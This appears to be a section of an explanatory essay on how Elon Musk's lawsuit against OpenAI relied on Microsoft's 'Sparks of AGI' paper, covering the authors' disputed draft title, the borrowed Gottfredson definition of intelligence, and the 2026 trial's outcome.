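Elon Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 February 2024, and quoted the Sparks paper as evidence that GPT-4 was AGI. Two days later, The New York Times published *Why Elon Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit Leans on A.I. Research From Microsoft*, by Karen Weise and Cade Metz. It ran in print on 4 March under the headline *Contentious Microsoft Research Behind a Lawsuit* (2024). Weise and Metz disclosed that the newspaper was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, which gave it some interest in making the two companies look bad. However, much of the new information in the article came from named Microsoft researchers.

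### The disagreement over the title

Readers had found the title "First Contact With an AGI System" in the source file a year earlier, but they could not tell from the file what the authors thought of it. Weise and Metz write that the researchers originally gave the paper this title, and that some of the team disagreed with the description. They name one who disagreed, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who had sat next to Peter Lee at the first demonstration.

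Horvitz told the newspaper that he would not call what the team was seeing artificial general intelligence. He said they saw "glimmers" when they probed the model, and that its outputs were surprisingly powerful at times.

The draft title was probably more than a placeholder, since colleagues took it seriously enough to object to it. Weise and Metz do not report who proposed it or how many of the fourteen authors were on each side. They mention the disagreement right after the draft title, which suggests that the disagreement is why the title was dropped, but they do not say so.

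In May 2023, Bubeck and Lee had told The New York Times that they were unsure what to call the system's behaviour and chose "Sparks of AGI" for its appeal to other researchers. Both accounts can be true, since a team that disagreed about whether the system was AGI might well describe itself as unsure. But "unsure" suggests that everyone was equally puzzled, whereas Horvitz definitely thought the draft title was wrong. Metz did not report Bubeck or Lee mentioning Horvitz's objection, though he may not have asked.

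Horvitz's description is also milder than the paper he signed. "Glimmers" and "sparks" mean much the same thing, so he could have been comfortable with the published title. But in the abstract, the authors put "we believe" before their claim about an early AGI system. He may have thought "yet still incomplete" was enough of a hedge, or he may have accepted a sentence he would not have written himself, as co-authors often do. Their opinions varied more than a reader would guess from the word "we", and David Kestenbaum's report that all fourteen came to similar conclusions needs some qualification.

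### Critics inside Microsoft, and the paper's influence

Weise and Metz report that some of the paper's critics worked at Microsoft and worried that it lacked rigour and fed a marketing frenzy about AI. This was new, since both critics named in Metz's 2023 article were academics. Employees presumably had little to gain from criticising their own laboratory. But without knowing who they were, or whether they had used early GPT-4, it is hard to say how much their objections add to Maarten Sap's complaint. Their objections do make it less likely that the whole company was behind the paper as publicity.

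By March 2024, more than 1,500 papers had cited the Sparks paper, according to Google Scholar. Researchers were still citing it two years later, sometimes without its caveats. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) credits Bubeck and colleagues with making explicit the claim that large language models have a form of general intelligence, and with showing that GPT-4 could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Gary Marcus thought nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the tasks were novel to GPT-4.

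### The borrowed definition of intelligence

In the first version of the paper, the authors took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 experts. Weise and Metz report that the definition came from a Wall Street Journal opinion piece defending *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray that had caused an outcry over its treatment of race and intelligence. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote the piece, which included claims about IQ differences between racial and ethnic groups. She republished it as a journal editorial in 1997, which is why some readers date the definition to 1994 and others to 1997.

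The connection was public long before the newspaper reported it. On 12 April 2023, Bjarnason (2023) published a short note on his website, *Linda Gottfredson*, pointing out that Gottfredson had written the definition on which Microsoft's paper was built. He linked to a page about her by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil-rights organisation. Weise and Metz added the authors' explanation.

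By then the authors had replaced the definition. In the revised paper, they write that intelligence has no generally agreed definition but is broadly accepted to cover a wide range of abilities rather than one kind of task. They then describe an AGI as a system with broad capabilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above human level. All of these abilities were also on the old list, so removing the embarrassing source did not make their main claim any easier to defend.

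Lee and Horvitz disagreed about where the original wording came from. Lee said in a 2023 interview that the team had taken it from Wikipedia, and that they were mortified to learn of its link to *The Bell Curve* and changed the wording immediately. Horvitz wrote in an email that he was personally responsible. He said he had seen the definition in a paper by a co-founder of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and had not noticed the passages about race in the original. The team learned of those passages from a post on X, he said, and were horrified.

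The newspaper does not name the paper Horvitz meant, but Legg and Hutter (2007), *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, would fit. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gathered some seventy definitions, including the one used in "Sparks of AGI". Legg and Hutter credit it to a "common statement with 52 expert signatories" and cite Gottfredson's editorial as a numbered reference. Someone who copied the definition from their paper would have seen nothing about race without looking up the editorial.

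Lee's version is harder to match. Legg and Hutter also list an October 2006 Wikipedia definition that mentions the capacities to reason, plan, solve problems and think abstractly. Someone could easily confuse it with the 1994 statement's definition, but the Wikipedia wording calls intelligence a property of mind and leaves out learning from experience. Lee could still be right, because Wikipedia also has an article about the 1994 statement.

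Horvitz is probably the better witness, since he was describing something he had done himself, while Lee may have been repeating what a colleague told him. The source of the wording matters because the paper's main claim depends on what intelligence means. The head of the laboratory apparently did not know who had supplied the definition, and it seems that none of the authors had read the cited piece closely enough to notice what else was in it. This supports the critics who said the paper lacked rigour.

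Bubeck's team started from the literature on human intelligence, more or less by accident, and then dropped it. This also complicates a remark in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which finds it surprising that AI researchers argue about general intelligence largely without consulting that literature.

### How Musk used the paper

In his *Complaint* (2024), Musk begins his argument with the founding of OpenAI in 2015. He alleges that he, Altman and Greg Brockman agreed to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity through a non-profit laboratory, and to share its technology unless safety required otherwise. In September 2020, OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an earlier language model. According to Musk, the licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's non-profit board was to determine when the company had reached AGI.

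Musk argued that GPT-4 is AGI. He cited its exam results, including a 90th-percentile score on the bar exam, and the judgement of "Microsoft's own scientists" in the Sparks paper. If he is right, GPT-4 fell outside the licence, and OpenAI broke the founding agreement by letting Microsoft have it. He asked the court to declare that GPT-4 was AGI and that Microsoft had no licence to it.

The Decoder singled out Musk's sentence calling GPT-4 "an AGI algorithm" as central. He made the claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their client believes but does not know firsthand. That made the Sparks paper important to him, because its authors had spent months with the model.

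Each time Musk quotes the paper's sentence about an early AGI system, he includes the words "yet still incomplete", but then argues as if they were not there. The paragraph after one of these quotations begins with OpenAI "having reached the threshold of AGI". An incomplete version may well be below that threshold, as Bubeck had implied by accepting the label "lowercase" AGI. Musk also ignores the authors' disclaimer when he discusses the paper.

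Shortly after quoting the paper, he does mention one of the model's gaps, writing that systems like GPT-4 produce their output a piece at a time and cannot backtrack. This is close to the weakness in planning that Bubeck's team had found. He brings it up to suggest that Q*, a project OpenAI was reportedly working on, might be a clearer case of AGI, which weakens the claim that GPT-4 was already AGI.

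Weise summarised Musk's argument in an interview for the Seattle public radio station KUOW, titled *Elon Musk relies on Microsoft research in lawsuit against OpenAI*: "Elon is basically saying that Microsoft is saying, 'We have achieved AGI.'" Microsoft had not said this. Fourteen of its researchers had made a weaker claim, and at least one of them did not think GPT-4 was AGI.

Even a bolder paper would not have settled whether GPT-4 was AGI, because by Musk's account that decision belonged to OpenAI's board, and he does not claim that the board ever found GPT-4 to be AGI. He argues that the board lost its independence in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, reinstated him within days and lost most of its members. He calls the new board "captured, conflicted, and compliant" and predicts that it will always find AGI to be a day away, like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*. So he wanted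 a judge to decide. M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, noticed that Musk's lawyers had also prepared for Microsoft and OpenAI to call the paper flawed. Musk could answer that the companies had a business interest in saying so.

The day after Musk sued, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told employees that GPT-4 was not AGI. In the message, which the newspaper saw, he wrote that GPT-4 could solve small tasks in many jobs but that people still did vastly more of the economy's work. KUOW also quotes him as saying that an AGI would be "a highly autonomous system" able to find new solutions to longstanding problems, which GPT-4 could not do. Kwon had an interest in a more demanding definition of AGI than Musk, who defined it as a machine with intelligence "for a wide variety of tasks like a human" and had an interest in a definition that was easy to meet. The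 Sparks paper does not contradict Kwon, since it says that GPT-4 has no motives or goals of its own.

In his passages about the paper, Musk quotes only the published text. The draft title would have suited him better because it was unhedged, but once Horvitz had spoken to the newspaper, OpenAI could have answered that the authors had disagreed about the title.

The lawsuit is also relevant to the charge that the paper was a public-relations exercise. If Musk was right about the licence, any finding that GPT-4 was AGI would have threatened Microsoft's rights to the model, so a company lawyer would have had good reason to prefer "Sparks" to "First Contact With an AGI System". It is only a guess that a lawyer influenced the title, and Weise and Metz report nothing to suggest that one was involved.

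### What the courts decided

OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in a court filing that March, according to Fortune (2024). Musk withdrew it in June, before any court had ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. He filed a new complaint in federal court on 5 August 2024, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. In January 2026, a federal judge in Oakland refused to dismiss his claims and ordered a jury trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

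By the end of the trial, Musk's remaining claims were that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury no longer had to decide the argument about the licence, and could have decided these claims without determining whether GPT-4 was AGI.

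AGI still came up in Musk's testimony. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he recalled a plan for OpenAI's for-profit arm to cease to exist once somebody had "figured out" AGI. According to Adi Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Musk also told the jury that AGI was getting close and guessed that AI would be as smart as any human as soon as the following year. Two years earlier, he had asked a court to declare that AGI already existed. He gave the jury a stricter definition than the one in his first complaint, which may explain the difference, but it hardly supports the claim about GPT-4.

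On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and threw out the case, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk had missed a three-year time limit, and the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune (2026). He said he would appeal, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact on substantial evidence.

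No court ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. The Sparks paper also seems to have played little part in the trial. The Verge does not mention it in a round-up of the exhibits, though it may still be among them, and none of the Microsoft witnesses GeekWire named at the start (Satya Nadella, Kevin Scott and Amy Hood) wrote it. Lawyers would have had much more reason to ask for the authors' emails about the title in a trial about the licence than in the case that went to the jury.
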